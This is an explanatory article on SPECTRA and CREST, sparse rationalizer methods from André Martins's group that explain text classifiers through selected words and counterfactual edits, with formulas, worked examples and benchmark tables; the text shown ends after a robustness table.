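# SPECTRA and CREST: André Martins's sparse rationalizers for explaining text classifiers

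## What a rationale is, and what "faithful" and "plausible" mean

SPECTRA and CREST are two methods for training text classifiers, programs that assign a text one of a fixed set of labels, such as "positive review" or "negative review". With each label, the classifier gives a short explanation taken from the text. Both methods come from the group of André Martins, who works on machine learning. He is an associate professor at Instituto Superior Técnico, the engineering school of the University of Lisbon, and a researcher at the Instituto de Telecomunicações. During this work he was also vice president of AI research at Unbabel, a translation company.

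*SPECTRA* (Guerreiro and Martins, 2021) is a classifier that picks out a few words under a length limit and decides from those words alone. *CREST* (Treviso, Ross and colleagues, 2023) uses SPECTRA to choose which words to rewrite so that a text takes a different label. Nuno Guerreiro and Marcos Treviso worked at the same two Lisbon institutions, Treviso as Martins's doctoral student, and Alexis Ross was at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The European Research Council helped fund both papers through DeepSPIN, a project that Martins coordinated from 2018 to 2023. The project's main applications were translation and parsing, but one of its aims was to build structure into neural networks in ways that would make them easier to interpret.

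In the abstract of a 2022 talk, on the University of Manchester's *ADSAI 2022 Invited Speakers* page, Martins wrote that language systems keep getting more accurate, but people still need ways to understand their predictions and to know "when to question or to bypass them". Another of his abstracts from that year, *From Sparse Modeling to Sparse Communication*, helps show why he uses selected words as explanations. Neural networks compute with continuous quantities, while people communicate mostly in discrete symbols. A few selected words form a discrete message, and the technical difficulty is getting a network to produce one without disrupting the continuous mathematics used to train it.

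### How a rationalizer decides

Take a made-up film review: "A slow start but a wonderful, moving film." An ordinary classifier reads all eight words and returns "positive". A rationalizer does the job with two neural networks. The first, the generator, reads the whole review and gives each word a score. From the scores it forms a mask $z$, a list of eight numbers between 0 and 1. In the simplest case every entry is either 0 or 1, and a sensible mask for this review would be

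$$z = (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0),$$

which keeps "wonderful" and "moving". Inside the machine each word is a vector, a long list of numbers, so the next step is plain multiplication. Each word's vector is multiplied by its entry in the mask, which turns six of the eight vectors into zeros and leaves two as they were. The second network, the predictor, computes the label from what remains:

$$\hat{y} = \text{pred}(z \odot x),$$

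where $x$ stands for the word vectors and $\odot$ for entry-by-entry multiplication. The selected words, "wonderful, moving", are the rationale. A mask entry of 0.3 would pass a word on at reduced strength.

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) introduced this arrangement in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*. They wanted rationales that were short and coherent, yet sufficient for the same prediction. Their training data contained no rationales, so the generator had to learn which words to pick based on how well the predictor then predicted the label of the whole text. According to the survey *Learning with Latent Structures in Natural Language Processing* (2022), the model performed about as well as one that read the full text, while usually keeping no more than 30% of it.

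Many other explanation methods start from a classifier that has already been trained. Some compute how sensitive the output is to small changes in each word's vector. Others delete a word and record how the output changes, or fit a simpler model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of the text. The classifier still takes all eight words as input, and the highlighted ones are an inference about how it decides. Treviso and Martins (2020), in *The Explanation Game*, argued that building the explainer into the classifier favours faithfulness, because the mechanism that explains the decision can then also influence it. However, a rationalizer cannot explain a classifier that somebody else has already trained and deployed, and discarding words can reduce accuracy.

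### Faithful and plausible

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model used to make its decision. For a rationale, this means the prediction depended on the selected words. An explanation is plausible if it agrees with the one people would give. It can have either property without the other, because the model may rely on different words than people would.

Suppose that in some collection of reviews the favourable ones nearly always contain the word "film" and the unfavourable ones "movie". A classifier trained on them may learn to rely on those two words and little else. Suppose also that an after-the-fact tool, used to explain the classifier's verdict on the review above, highlights "wonderful, moving". This explanation is plausible because any reader would accept it, but it is unfaithful because changing "film" to "movie" would reverse the verdict, while deleting "wonderful"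 would have no effect.

Now train a rationalizer on the same collection. Its generator selects the single word "film", and its predictor answers "positive". As a reason for liking a film this is absurd, and no annotator would have marked it. But the predictor received nothing else, so the rationale is faithful to the predictor's decision and thoroughly implausible. It is arguably the more useful of the two explanations, because it exposes the fault. (The guarantee reaches only as far as the predictor: the generator read the whole review, and the rationale does not reveal why it settled on "film".)

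Plausibility is much easier to measure than faithfulness. Researchers ask people to highlight the words that justify a label, then count how many of them overlap with the model's selected words. Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, reported precision, the share of the model's selected words that fall inside the human highlight. Guerreiro and Martins used the F1 score, which also penalises a model for missing highlighted words. Treviso and Martins used a looser criterion, judging an explanation plausible to the extent that a reader given only the selected words could work out the classifier's answer. None of these methods measures faithfulness directly. In the "film" example, the unfaithful explanation would score better on all the overlap measures.

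### Why the two networks are hard to train together

Neural networks learn by gradient descent. The training program measures the error, calculates how it would change if each internal number moved slightly, and adjusts the numbers to reduce it. A yes-or-no choice of words breaks this procedure. If the score of "slow" is below the threshold for selection and rises a little, the word stays out, so the predictor's input and the error stay the same. The slope of the error is zero, which gives the generator no information about whether selecting "slow" would have helped. At the threshold, the error jumps and has no slope. The program can't try every mask either, because a text of $n$ words has $2^n$ of them, which is 256 for the eight-word review and about $10^{60}$ for a text of 200 words.

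Lei and colleagues got around this by chance. Their generator gives each word a probability of selection, and the program draws a mask at random from those probabilities. In the notation of Bastings and colleagues, training minimises the predictor's expected error plus two penalties on the mask:

$$\lambda_0 \sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} |z_i - z_{i+1}|.$$

The first sum counts the selected words. The second counts the places where the mask switches between 0 and 1, and so favours contiguity, meaning that selected words are next to each other. Selecting "wonderful" and "moving" gives 2 for each sum. Selecting "slow" and "wonderful", which are apart, gives 2 for the first and 4 for the second. The researcher fixes the weights $\lambda_0$ and $\lambda_1$ in advance.

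To estimate a gradient from random masks, Lei and colleagues used a technique called REINFORCE, or the score function estimator. It rests on the identity

$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}[\text{loss}(z)] = \mathbb{E}[\text{loss}(z)\, \nabla \log p(z \mid x)].$$

In practice, the program draws a mask, runs the predictor, and makes that mask less likely in proportion to how bad the prediction was. This update is correct on average over many draws, but a single draw is very noisy because one number scores the whole mask. If a mask happens to select both "wonderful" and "but" and the prediction is good, both words get credit.

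Bastings and colleagues reduced the noise with a different random mask, HardKuma. For each word, the program draws a number from the Kumaraswamy distribution, which lies between 0 and 1 and can be bell- or U-shaped. It then stretches the range slightly, for instance to run from −0.1 to 1.1, and sets anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1. With that range and both shape parameters at 0.5, about 16% of draws become exactly 0 and 21% exactly 1. The program makes each draw by putting a uniform random number through a smooth formula, so gradients can flow back through the formula to the generator and REINFORCE is no longer necessary. The chance of a 0 can also be calculated exactly, so the program can compute the expected number of selected words and adjust the penalty during training to reach a chosen selection rate.

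On a set of beer reviews with human highlights, HardKuma had higher precision than the earlier model at about the same rationale length. For comments on how the beer feels in the mouth, with 7% of the words selected, precision rose from 80.2% to 89.8%. For comments on appearance, it rose from 96.3% to 98.1%.

With sampling, the results still depended on luck. Guerreiro and Martins trained each model five times, changing only the random seed. On the IMDB film reviews, the original sampled model averaged an F1 score of 0.84 in predicting the label, but individual runs ranged from 0.72 to 0.88. Even these scores relied on a fixed rationale length, which Guerreiro and Martins had to impose at test time because sampled models of this type tended towards degeneration, the failure in which a rationalizer selects everything, nothing, or meaningless words. Classification alone does not push the generator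 to leave anything out, so with a weak penalty it can pass on the entire text and the rationalizer becomes an ordinary classifier. If the penalty is too strong, the generator does best by selecting nothing.

HardKuma's predictions were steadier, but its explanations varied so much between random seeds that they are awkward to rely on. Its agreement with the human highlights on beer reviews averaged 0.37 and ranged from 0.00 to 0.90 across the five seeds, because some runs ended in empty rationales. Guerreiro and Martins were promoting a rival method, but they report tuning HardKuma carefully, and its top score of 0.90 suggests they gave it a fair chance.

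### Sparse attention, and what it cannot control

Treviso and Martins took the chance out. Their starting point was attention, a standard component that gives every word a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. The usual formula, softmax, never gives a weight of exactly zero. People who use attention as an explanation therefore show the few words with the largest weights and ignore the rest, although the rest also fed into the decision. Treviso and Martins replaced softmax with sparsemax, a function that Martins and Astudillo had introduced in 2016. Given scores $s_i$, sparsemax returns

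$$p_i = \max(0,\; s_i - \tau),$$

with the threshold $\tau$ set so that the weights add up to 1. Any word with a score below $\tau$ gets exactly zero, and the words with weight left over form the rationale. With some invented scores for the film review, $\tau$ comes to 0.6:

| Word | Score | Softmax weight | Sparsemax weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.0 | 0.035 | 0 |
| slow | 0.2 | 0.117 | 0 |
| start | −0.5 | 0.058 | 0 |
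| but | −0.4 | 0.064 | 0 |
| a | −1.0 | 0.035 | 0 |
| wonderful | 1.3 | 0.351 | 0.7 |
| moving | 0.9 | 0.235 | 0.3 |
| film | 0.1 | 0.106 | 0 |

Highlighting only "wonderful" and "moving" leaves out 41% of the attention weight under softmax but none under sparsemax. A word with zero weight can still affect the prediction, because the classifier was a recurrent network, which passes information from word to word before attention applies. Sparsemax always gives the same mask for the same scores, and small changes in the selected words' scores change the weights smoothly, so training can use exact gradients.

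On IMDB, the sparsemax classifier was nearly as accurate as the one with ordinary softmax attention, getting 91.5% of reviews right against 91.8%. HardKuma got 91.1% and the model of Lei and colleagues 87.0%. HardKuma was well ahead on natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another), but there it used a stronger underlying network. Treviso and Martins also showed two annotators the words that sparsemax had selected from film reviews, about 13 per review, in shuffled order. The annotators correctly guessed the classifier's prediction 88% of the time.

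Sparsemax doesn't let the user set the length of the rationale, which is determined by the scores. If the score of "wonderful" in the table rose from 1.3 to 2.0, that word would take all the weight and "moving" would drop out. If all eight scores were equal, the rationale would include all eight words. In the experiments of Treviso and Martins, where nobody chose the lengths, the average rationale had 2.6 words on single sentences from film reviews, 12.9 on IMDB and 23.9 on Yelp reviews of businesses. Longer texts account for some of that spread.

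Sparsemax also does nothing to keep selected words together, and there is some evidence that people find unbroken stretches of text easier to read. Guerreiro and Martins tried a variant called fusedmax, which pushes adjacent words towards equal weights, but it made the rationale's length even less predictable. On the film-review sentences, the average rationale covered 14% of the text in one run and all of it in another. On the beer reviews, the range was 3% to 98%. Because fusedmax evens out neighbouring weights, the weights can become level across the whole text, and then no word gets a weight of zero. Neither version of sparse attention lets a user specify a rationale of at most a tenth of each review, preferably in one piece.

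## SPECTRA: selecting words by constrained optimisation

SPECTRA lets the user set a length limit and encourage the selection of neighbouring words. As in other rationalizers, the generator gives each word a score, positive if the word looks useful and negative if it doesn't. SPECTRA differs in how it turns these scores into a mask, which Guerreiro and Martins treat as an optimisation problem. Among all the masks within the length limit, the program looks for the one with the highest total score, including a small bonus for each pair of neighbouring words selected.

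### The best mask under a budget

For a text of $L$ words with scores $s_i$, a mask $z$ of zeros and ones has the total

$$\text{score}(z) = \sum_{i=1}^{L} s_i z_i + r \sum_{i=1}^{L-1} z_i z_{i+1}.$$

The first sum adds up the scores of the selected words. The product $z_i z_{i+1}$ is 1 only if both neighbours are in the rationale, so the second sum adds the bonus $r$ for every such pair. The budget is the constraint $\sum_i z_i \le B$. The user gives it as a percentage of the text, so a budget of 10% for a 200-word review means $B = 20$.

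Take the phrase "funny and moving", with invented scores of 1.0, −0.05 and 0.9 and a bonus of 0.1:

| Selected words | Sum of word scores | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| funny | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| funny, and | 0.95 | 0.1 | 1.05 |
| and, moving | 0.85 | 0.1 | 0.95 |
| funny, moving | 1.90 | 0 | 1.90 |
| funny, and, moving | 1.85 | 0.2 | 2.05 |

SPECTRA enforces the budget strictly but only encourages contiguity. With $B = 3$, it selects the whole phrase, because including "and" lowers the score by 0.05 but creates two neighbouring pairs worth 0.2. With $B = 2$, it selects "funny" and "moving", leaving a gap in the rationale. The bonus would have to exceed 0.95 for "funny and" to score higher.

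In their experiments, Guerreiro and Martins set the bonus to 0.001 or 0.005, far below the one in this example. At 0.005, including "and" would add 0.01 to the total and subtract 0.05, so the best mask would leave it out even with $B = 3$. How much such a small bonus matters depends on how large the generator's scores become. A later paper, *Sparse and Structured Hopfield Networks* (2024), adapts SPECTRA's design, and its results suggest that a small bonus does matter. On beer reviews, agreement with human highlights averaged 0.63 with a bonus of 0.001 and 0.42 without one, although the ranges over five seeds overlapped.

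Without the bonus, finding the best mask would be easy: take the $B$ highest scores and drop any that are negative. With it, the value of a word depends on its neighbours. Guerreiro and Martins handle this with a version of the Viterbi algorithm, which goes through the text from left to right and keeps only the best partial mask for each situation that could affect the rest. Here a situation consists of the number of words used so far, $b$, and whether the latest word is on (selected) or off. The best totals after word $i$ are

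$$V_i(b, \text{on}) = s_i + \max\{V_{i-1}(b-1, \text{off}),\; V_{i-1}(b-1, \text{on}) + r\},$$

$$V_i(b, \text{off}) = \max\{V_{i-1}(b, \text{off}),\; V_{i-1}(b, \text{on})\}.$$

After the last word, the program picks the largest total with $b \le B$ and traces back the choices that led to it. The number of steps grows in proportion to $L \times B$. For 200 words and $B = 20$, the program computes about 8,400 numbers, while a full search would compare about $2 \times 10^{27}$ masks. *Hopfield-Fenchel-Young Networks* (2024) uses the same construction to model memory, but requires exactly $k$ selected items. SPECTRA sets only an upper limit, so the program can select fewer than $B$ words if the remaining words have negative scores.

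### Making the mask trainable

On its own, this search brings back the trouble with yes-or-no choices: the gradient is zero nearly everywhere. SPECTRA's remedy comes from Niculae and Martins (2020), in *LP-SparseMAP*. The mask entries may take any value between 0 and 1, and the program maximises

$$\text{score}(z) - \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert z \rVert^2,$$

where $\lVert z \rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. Raising an entry $z_i$ slightly now gains $s_i$ per unit but costs $z_i$, so each further increase is worth less than the one before. If there is no neighbour bonus, the solution is

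$$z_i = \min(1, \max(0,\; s_i - \tau)).$$

The threshold $\tau$ is zero if the entries already sum to at most the budget $B$. Otherwise it rises until their sum falls to $B$. This is the sparsemax formula, except that the entries can sum to anything up to $B$ instead of exactly 1, and each entry is capped at 1. Several words can therefore reach the predictor with a weight of 1 each, whereas under sparsemax the selected words share a total weight of 1.

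Suppose the text is "Brilliant, touching little film", the budget is two words and there is no bonus. The threshold comes to 0.25:

| Word | Score | Best 0/1 mask | Mask with the squared term | The same, at temperature 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brilliant | 2.0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| touching | 1.2 | 1 | 0.95 | 1 |
| little | 0.3 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| film | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the score of "touching" rises from 1.20 to 1.22, its entry rises to 0.96 and that of "little" falls to 0.04. This slightly changes the predictor's input, and with it the error, so the generator gets an exact gradient without sampling. The entries for "Brilliant" and "film" stay at 1 and 0 when the scores change slightly, so only the words near the borderline contribute to the gradient.

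Because the budget limits the sum of the entries, fractions let three words through here on a budget of two. Guerreiro and Martins control this by dividing all the scores by a temperature before solving. At a temperature of 0.1, the four scores become 20, 12, 3 and −5, and the mask is exactly (1, 1, 0, 0). *Discrete Latent Structure in Neural Networks* (2023) notes that the relaxed solution coincides with the best 0/1 mask when the model is very confident. But a mask of exact zeros and ones has no slope, so training needs some fractional entries. Guerreiro and Martins trained at temperatures between 0.05 and 0.2 and tested at 0.001. In the budget-only case, a word can keep a fractional entry at the test temperature only if its score is within 0.001 of another word's or of zero.

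With a neighbour bonus the simple threshold formula no longer applies. The program can instead use an algorithm from *SparseMAP* (2018), an earlier paper by Niculae, Martins and two colleagues, which reaches the solution by running the best-mask search repeatedly. The four-word example is simple enough to follow by hand:

1. The search returns "Brilliant, touching". The program subtracts this mask from the scores, leaving 1.0, 0.2, 0.3 and −0.5.
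2. It searches again. "Brilliant, little" now scores 1.3, against 1.2 for the first mask, so the program keeps both and calculates the best blend, which is 95% of the first and 5% of the second.
3. It subtracts the blended mask from the original scores. "Touching" and "little" are now level at 0.25, no other mask does better, and the program stops.

The answer, (1, 0.95, 0.05, 0), is the one in the table. It blends only two of the 11 masks that the budget allows. The program can also compute the gradient from the intermediate results.

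### Factor graphs and links between sentences

LP-SparseMAP can also handle several overlapping rules. Niculae and Martins describe such a problem as a factor graph. It contains variables, such as an on/off choice for each word, and factors that each score or restrict some of the variables. The solver works on each factor separately, averages the answers where they differ, and repeats until they match. The result is an approximation because the final values may not correspond to any weighted average of valid masks.

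Selecting words under a budget takes $L$ factors, one for each of the $L - 1$ neighbouring pairs and one for the budget. Guerreiro and Martins merged them into a single factor, solved by the left-to-right search described above. With only one factor there is nothing to reconcile, so LP-SparseMAP is no longer approximate and reduces to SparseMAP.

A budget can also help a network learn. Niculae and Martins tested this on ListOps, a set of artificial nested expressions, such as the maximum of several numbers, one of which is itself the minimum of others. Their network had to build a tree over each expression and use it to label every operator with its number of arguments. When they limited each item to five branches, test accuracy rose from 68.7% to 82.8%.

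Because the rules are separate from the solver, a researcher can change the rules and keep the training method. Guerreiro and Martins did this for natural language inference, in which a model judges one sentence, the hypothesis, against another that is taken as true, the premise. The rationale is then a matching, a set of links between the words of the two sentences. For the premise "A man sleeps" and the hypothesis "A person rests", the generator scores each of the nine word pairs by multiplying the two words' vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. The solver turns these scores into a three-by-three table of mask entries.

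In the first version, an XOR factor gives each premise word exactly one link, and an AtMostOne factor allows each hypothesis word at most one. A sensible result would link "A" with "A", "man" with "person" and "sleeps" with "rests". The two rules conflict if the premise has more words than the hypothesis. A looser version applies AtMostOne to both sentences, so a word without a counterpart can stay unlinked. Another version adds a BUDGET factor that limits the total number of links. Guerreiro and Martins allowed four links on SNLI, a standard collection of sentence pairs, and six on MNLI, where the average premise is about 50% longer.

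These factors do overlap, because every link is subject to one rule for its premise word and another for its hypothesis word. The solver therefore works in rounds, up to 10 in training and 1,000 in testing. A pass through the SNLI training data took 53 minutes with the first two sets of rules and 56 with the budget, compared with 26 for an ordinary network of the same type.

### Accuracy

Guerreiro and Martins tested word selection on five collections of English text. SST has single sentences from film reviews and IMDB has whole reviews, both labelled positive or negative. AgNews has news stories on four topics. The other two contain hotel and beer reviews that rate several aspects, but they used only the ratings for the hotel's location and the beer's appearance. The budget was 20% of the words for SST, AgNews and IMDB, 15% for the hotel reviews and 10% for the beer reviews.

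The networks have 1.8 million trainable parameters, which was small even for 2021. They represent each word as a GloVe vector, 300 numbers computed in advance from a large body of text. The encoders are BiLSTMs, recurrent networks that read the text in both directions. Guerreiro and Martins tried this set-up first and kept it because its results were competitive with those published for rationalizers based on BERT, a larger pretrained network.

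The scores below are averages over five random seeds. The beer column shows the squared error in predicting the rating, so lower is better. The other columns show F1 averaged over the classes, where 1 is the best possible score.

| Method | SST | AgNews | IMDB | Hotels | Beer (error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.019 |
| SPECTRA | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.017 |
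| Sparsemax | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.019 |
| HardKuma | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.019 |

SPECTRA discards at least four-fifths of the words with little loss in performance. It matches the full-text classifier on IMDB and falls behind by 0.01 on AgNews and 0.03 on SST. It does better than full text on the hotel and beer reviews, perhaps because much of each review is about something other than the hotel's location or the beer's appearance. But the hotel test set has only 200 reviews, so the 0.04 lead there amounts to roughly eight reviews.

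Sparsemax is slightly ahead of SPECTRA on SST and AgNews and slightly behind on the rest. The gaps are small compared with the differences between seeds. On the hotel reviews, sparsemax ranged from 0.87 to 0.92 across seeds. These results give no general reason to prefer SPECTRA to sparsemax for accuracy.

The HardKuma row appears to contain a mistake. Guerreiro and Martins give its AgNews average as 0.90 with a range of 0.87 to 0.88, and its IMDB average as 0.87 with a range of 0.90 to 0.91. An average can't lie outside its range, so either the two averages or the two ranges were probably swapped. *Sparse and Structured Hopfield Networks* reprints the same figures. Treviso and Martins had earlier measured 91.1% accuracy for HardKuma on IMDB, which suggests that the averages were swapped. If so, HardKuma equals SPECTRA on IMDB and is further behind on AgNews.

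SPECTRA's F1 scores varied between runs by no more than 0.02 on any collection. The sampled model of Lei and colleagues ranged from 0.62 to 0.69 on the hotel reviews, and from 0.34 to 0.72 when its rationale had to be one unbroken stretch. That requirement also lowered its IMDB average from 0.84 to 0.65. SPECTRA's mild preference for neighbouring words seems to lower performance much less. In *Sparse and Structured Hopfield Networks*, average F1 was the same with and without this preference on SST, AgNews and IMDB, though the error on beer ratings rose from 0.017 to 0.020 with it.

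### Length and cost

SPECTRA's clearest advantage over sparse attention is control of length, because the user sets a maximum and the solver enforces it. The average sparsemax rationale covered 17% of the words on SST, 13% on AgNews, 11% on the beer reviews, 3% on the hotel reviews and 2% on IMDB. Fusedmax rationales, which varied widely in length on SST and the beer reviews, also ranged from 10% to 66% on AgNews. HardKuma can aim for a selection rate, but its runs on the beer reviews selected anywhere from 0% to 17% of the words.

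Guerreiro and Martins also varied the budget, with one run for each setting:

| Budget | SST | AgNews | IMDB | Hotels | Beer (error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.578 | 0.870 | 0.891 | 0.875 | 0.020 |
| 5% | 0.726 | 0.903 | 0.900 | 0.867 | 0.019 |
| 10% | 0.799 | 0.915 | 0.891 | 0.890 | 0.016 |
| 15% | 0.798 | 0.916 | 0.893 | 0.906 | 0.016 |
| 20% | 0.803 | 0.918 | 0.891 | 0.895 | 0.017 |

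The budget hardly matters on IMDB, so a few words from a long review are enough to tell whether the reviewer liked the film. SST needs a budget of about 10% because its texts are single sentences, and 2% of a sentence shorter than 50 words is less than one word. Raising the budget above 10% improves classification little on any of the five collections.

The sweep also allows a fairer comparison with sparsemax, which used far fewer words than SPECTRA on IMDB. With a budget of 2%, close to sparsemax's average there, SPECTRA scored about the same (0.891 against 0.89). On AgNews, SPECTRA scored slightly lower, with 0.915 at a budget of 10% and 0.916 at 15%, while sparsemax scored 0.93 using 13% of the words.

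This control makes SPECTRA slower, especially on long texts. One pass through the IMDB training data took 600 seconds with SPECTRA and 120 with either sparsemax or HardKuma. On the short sentences of SST, SPECTRA took 20 seconds, sparsemax 15 and HardKuma 18. The search for the best mask takes time proportional to $L \times B$, and since $B$ is a percentage of $L$, doubling the length of a text quadruples the search time.

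SPECTRA needs less tuning than HardKuma. To get good results from HardKuma, Guerreiro and Martins had to adjust both the network and the procedure that controls its selection rate. They also had to train it for the maximum number of passes, because stopping when the score no longer improved often favoured models that selected almost the whole text. With SPECTRA, they could stop early and set the rationale length directly. They still had to search manually over three values for the temperature and two for the neighbour bonus.

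## CREST: rewriting the selected words to change the label

A rationale shows which words a classifier used, but not which other words would have changed its decision. Counterfactuals supply that information. A counterfactual is an edited version of a text that carries a different label from the original, such as a negative review that becomes positive when "terrible" gives way to "superb". Treviso and colleagues judged the counterfactuals that CREST writes by four properties, with an automatic measure for each:

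- **Validity:** the edited text should really have the new label. The measure is the percentage of edits to which a separate classifier assigns the intended label.
- **Closeness:** the edit should be small. The measure is the edit distance (the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions), scaled for length, so 0 means no change.
- **Fluency:** the text should read naturally. The measure is perplexity, which is low when a language model, here GPT-2, can easily predict each next word.
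- **Diversity:** the edits should vary. The measure is self-BLEU, the overlap in wording between texts, and lower is better.

### How CREST edits a text

In one of the printed examples, from SNLI, the premise describes a woman hitting a tennis ball and the hypothesis is "A woman is playing tennis", so the label is entailment. CREST turns this into a contradiction in two stages. First, the masker, a SPECTRA rationalizer already trained on the task, selects words within its budget, and the program replaces them with blanks. Then the editor, a small version of the language model T5, fills the blanks. It receives everything except the selected words, which are the only words a rationalizer's predictor would receive. The new hypothesis is "A woman is playing basketball."

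The editor learns this without seeing any counterfactuals. During training, the program puts the true label in front of a text with blanks, and T5 learns to restore the missing words. The label helps T5 guess them. If the label is "entailment", for example, the missing word in "A woman is playing ___" is probably something mentioned in the premise. To produce a counterfactual, the program puts the opposite label in front. In the natural language inference task, Treviso and colleagues switched only between entailment and contradiction and left out neutral pairs, where the label's meaning is subtler.

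The closest earlier method is MiCE, which Alexis Ross, later a co-author of CREST, published with two colleagues in 2021. MiCE also masks words and fills the gaps with T5, but it uses gradients to find the words that most affect a trained classifier's output. It then runs a binary search for the smallest share of masked words that still changes the label, so it has to generate and check several versions of every text. CREST makes only one pass, with a fixed budget of masked words, but its edits are larger.

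### How good the edits are

For the comparison, Treviso and colleagues gave MiCE a T5-based classifier like SPECTRA's. They ran it with its search and also with fixed shares of masked words. On IMDB the results were:

| Method | Validity (%) | Edit distance | Perplexity | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human edits | 93.44 | 0.14 | 72.9 | 81.7 |
| MiCE, with search | 72.13 | 0.20 | 76.7 | 73.8 |
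| MiCE, 30% masked | 76.80 | 0.39 | 79.4 | 49.6 |
| CREST, 30% masked | 75.82 | 0.33 | 67.3 | 57.6 |
| MiCE, 50% masked | 83.20 | 0.65 | 89.9 | 20.7 |
| CREST, 50% masked | 93.24 | 0.66 | 50.7 | 23.1 |

And on SNLI:

| Method | Validity (%) | Edit distance | Perplexity | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human edits | 93.88 | 0.42 | 65.3 | 35.8 |
| MiCE, with search | 76.17 | 0.35 | 63.9 | 42.2 |
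| MiCE, 30% masked | 77.26 | 0.40 | 59.7 | 34.1 |
| CREST, 30% masked | 75.45 | 0.29 | 62.0 | 41.4 |
| MiCE, 50% masked | 84.48 | 0.52 | 68.3 | 24.3 |
| CREST, 50% masked | 81.23 | 0.41 | 62.6 | 30.5 |

CREST's clear win over MiCE is on IMDB at 50% masking, where its validity is ten points higher for edits of the same size. At 30% masking, the two have about the same validity. On SNLI, MiCE has higher validity at equal masking but changes more of the text. When the edits are similar in size, at a distance of about 0.4, CREST has the higher validity, 81.23% against 77.26%. Treviso and colleagues write that CREST wins this last comparison "across the board", but MiCE has the better perplexity, 59.7 against 62.6.

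At 50% masking, CREST's IMDB reviews have a perplexity of 50.7, which is better than that of the human edits and the original reviews (66.5 for the originals). These scores need careful interpretation because predictable text scores well, and stock phrases about bad acting are very predictable. Perplexity can also fail to reflect obvious damage. In one printed example, the original review praises Walter Matthau as Einstein, and CREST's version includes "The acting is unhau", probably because the mask removed only part of the actor's name.

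In a small blind study, two PhD students rated 50 examples from IMDB and two others rated 50 from SNLI, all on a five-point scale. The automatic edits used 50% masking. On IMDB, validity averaged 4.60 for human edits, 4.06 for CREST and 2.76 for MiCE, and naturalness averaged 4.36, 3.44 and 2.29. The raters therefore scored CREST well above MiCE but below people on IMDB, while the automatic classifier had put CREST level with people. On SNLI, CREST and the human edits both averaged 4.89 for validity, and MiCE averaged 4.35.

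### Whether so large an edit still explains anything

An edit distance of 0.66 means that roughly two-thirds of the review has changed. Human editors changed the label with a distance of 0.14. If replacing "terrible" makes a review positive, the reader learns that the word mattered, but replacing two-thirds of the words shows only that a different review gets a different label. *LLMs Don’t Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) reports the same problem in language models that write counterfactuals for their own decisions. The models' edits usually changed the label but were far from minimal, so they offered little insight into the decision. When told to make minimal edits, the models typically changed too little to alter the prediction.

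Users can lower CREST's masking budget, but at 30% masking about a quarter of the edits fail to change the label. Discarding edits that the masker's predictor doesn't assign to the new label raises validity at this level from 75.82% to 86.36% on IMDB and from 75.45% to 96.39% on SNLI.

A second difficulty is that validity was judged by a RoBERTa classifier, separate from the SPECTRA model that chose the words. A high score is evidence that the text now deserves the other label, but it doesn't establish that the edit changed the decision of the model a user wants explained. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Truth or Twist?*, also distinguish between explanations, which have to change the model's prediction, and new training examples, which have to change the true label. CREST's main validity results bear on the edits as training examples, which is how the rest of the method uses them.

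### Training a rationalizer on pairs

The simplest way to use counterfactuals is to add them to the training data as extra texts. This ignores the fact that each one belongs to a particular original. CREST's second half trains a new SPECTRA rationalizer on the pairs. The same network processes both texts in what Treviso and colleagues call two flows. From the original it produces a rationale $z$ and a prediction $\hat{y}$, and from the counterfactual a rationale $\tilde{z}$ and a prediction $\tilde{y}$. Training minimises

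$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_f(y_f, \hat{y}) + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_c(y_c, \tilde{y}) + \lambda\, \Omega(z, \tilde{z}).$$

The first term is the error on the original, whose label is $y_f$. The second is the error on the counterfactual, whose label is $y_c$. The third is a penalty on the two rationales:

$$\Omega(z, \tilde{z}) = \lVert z - z^\star \rVert^2 + \lVert \tilde{z} - \tilde{z}^\star \rVert^2.$$

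Here $z^\star$ is the original masker's mask, and $\tilde{z}^\star$ marks the words that the editor inserted or substituted. In the tennis example, if the masker had selected only "tennis", $z^\star$ would be 1 for "tennis" and $\tilde{z}^\star$ would be 1 for "basketball", with zeros elsewhere. If the new rationalizer assigns 0.5 each to "playing" and "tennis" in the original, the first part of the penalty is $0.5^2 + 0.5^2 = 0.5$. If it selects exactly "basketball" in the counterfactual, the second part is 0.

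Treviso and colleagues call this agreement regularization, but the formula compares each rationale with its own fixed target, not $z$ with $\tilde{z}$. The two rationales agree only because both targets cover the same part of the text. As a result, the new rationalizer learns to imitate the old one. If the masker had relied on an accidental cue, like the word "film" in the made-up review collection, the penalty would push the new model towards the same cue.

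Treviso and colleagues kept the weights small, setting $\alpha$ to 0.01 on both tasks and $\lambda$ to 0.001 on IMDB and 0.1 on SNLI. With this $\alpha$, an error on a counterfactual counted one hundredth as much as an error on an original example. They used 30% masking and scaled the budget for each counterfactual to the number of words the editor had written.

### Robustness

A robust classifier stays accurate on texts unlike its training data. Treviso and colleagues trained on IMDB and tested on four other collections of reviews. These are the percentages of correct answers, averaged over five seeds:

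| Training data | Rotten Tomatoes | SST-2 | Amazon | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 76.5 | 79.8 | 86.0 | 88.5 |
| Plus human edits (8%) | 76.6 | 80.7 | 86.3 | 89.1 |
| Plus all CREST edits (100%) | 76.7 | 80.6 | 86.4 | 89.1 |
| Plus filtered CREST edits (4%) | 77.7 | 80.8 | 87.0 | 89.8 |
| Pairs, with the CREST loss | 77.3 | 81.1 | 86.8 | 89.3 |

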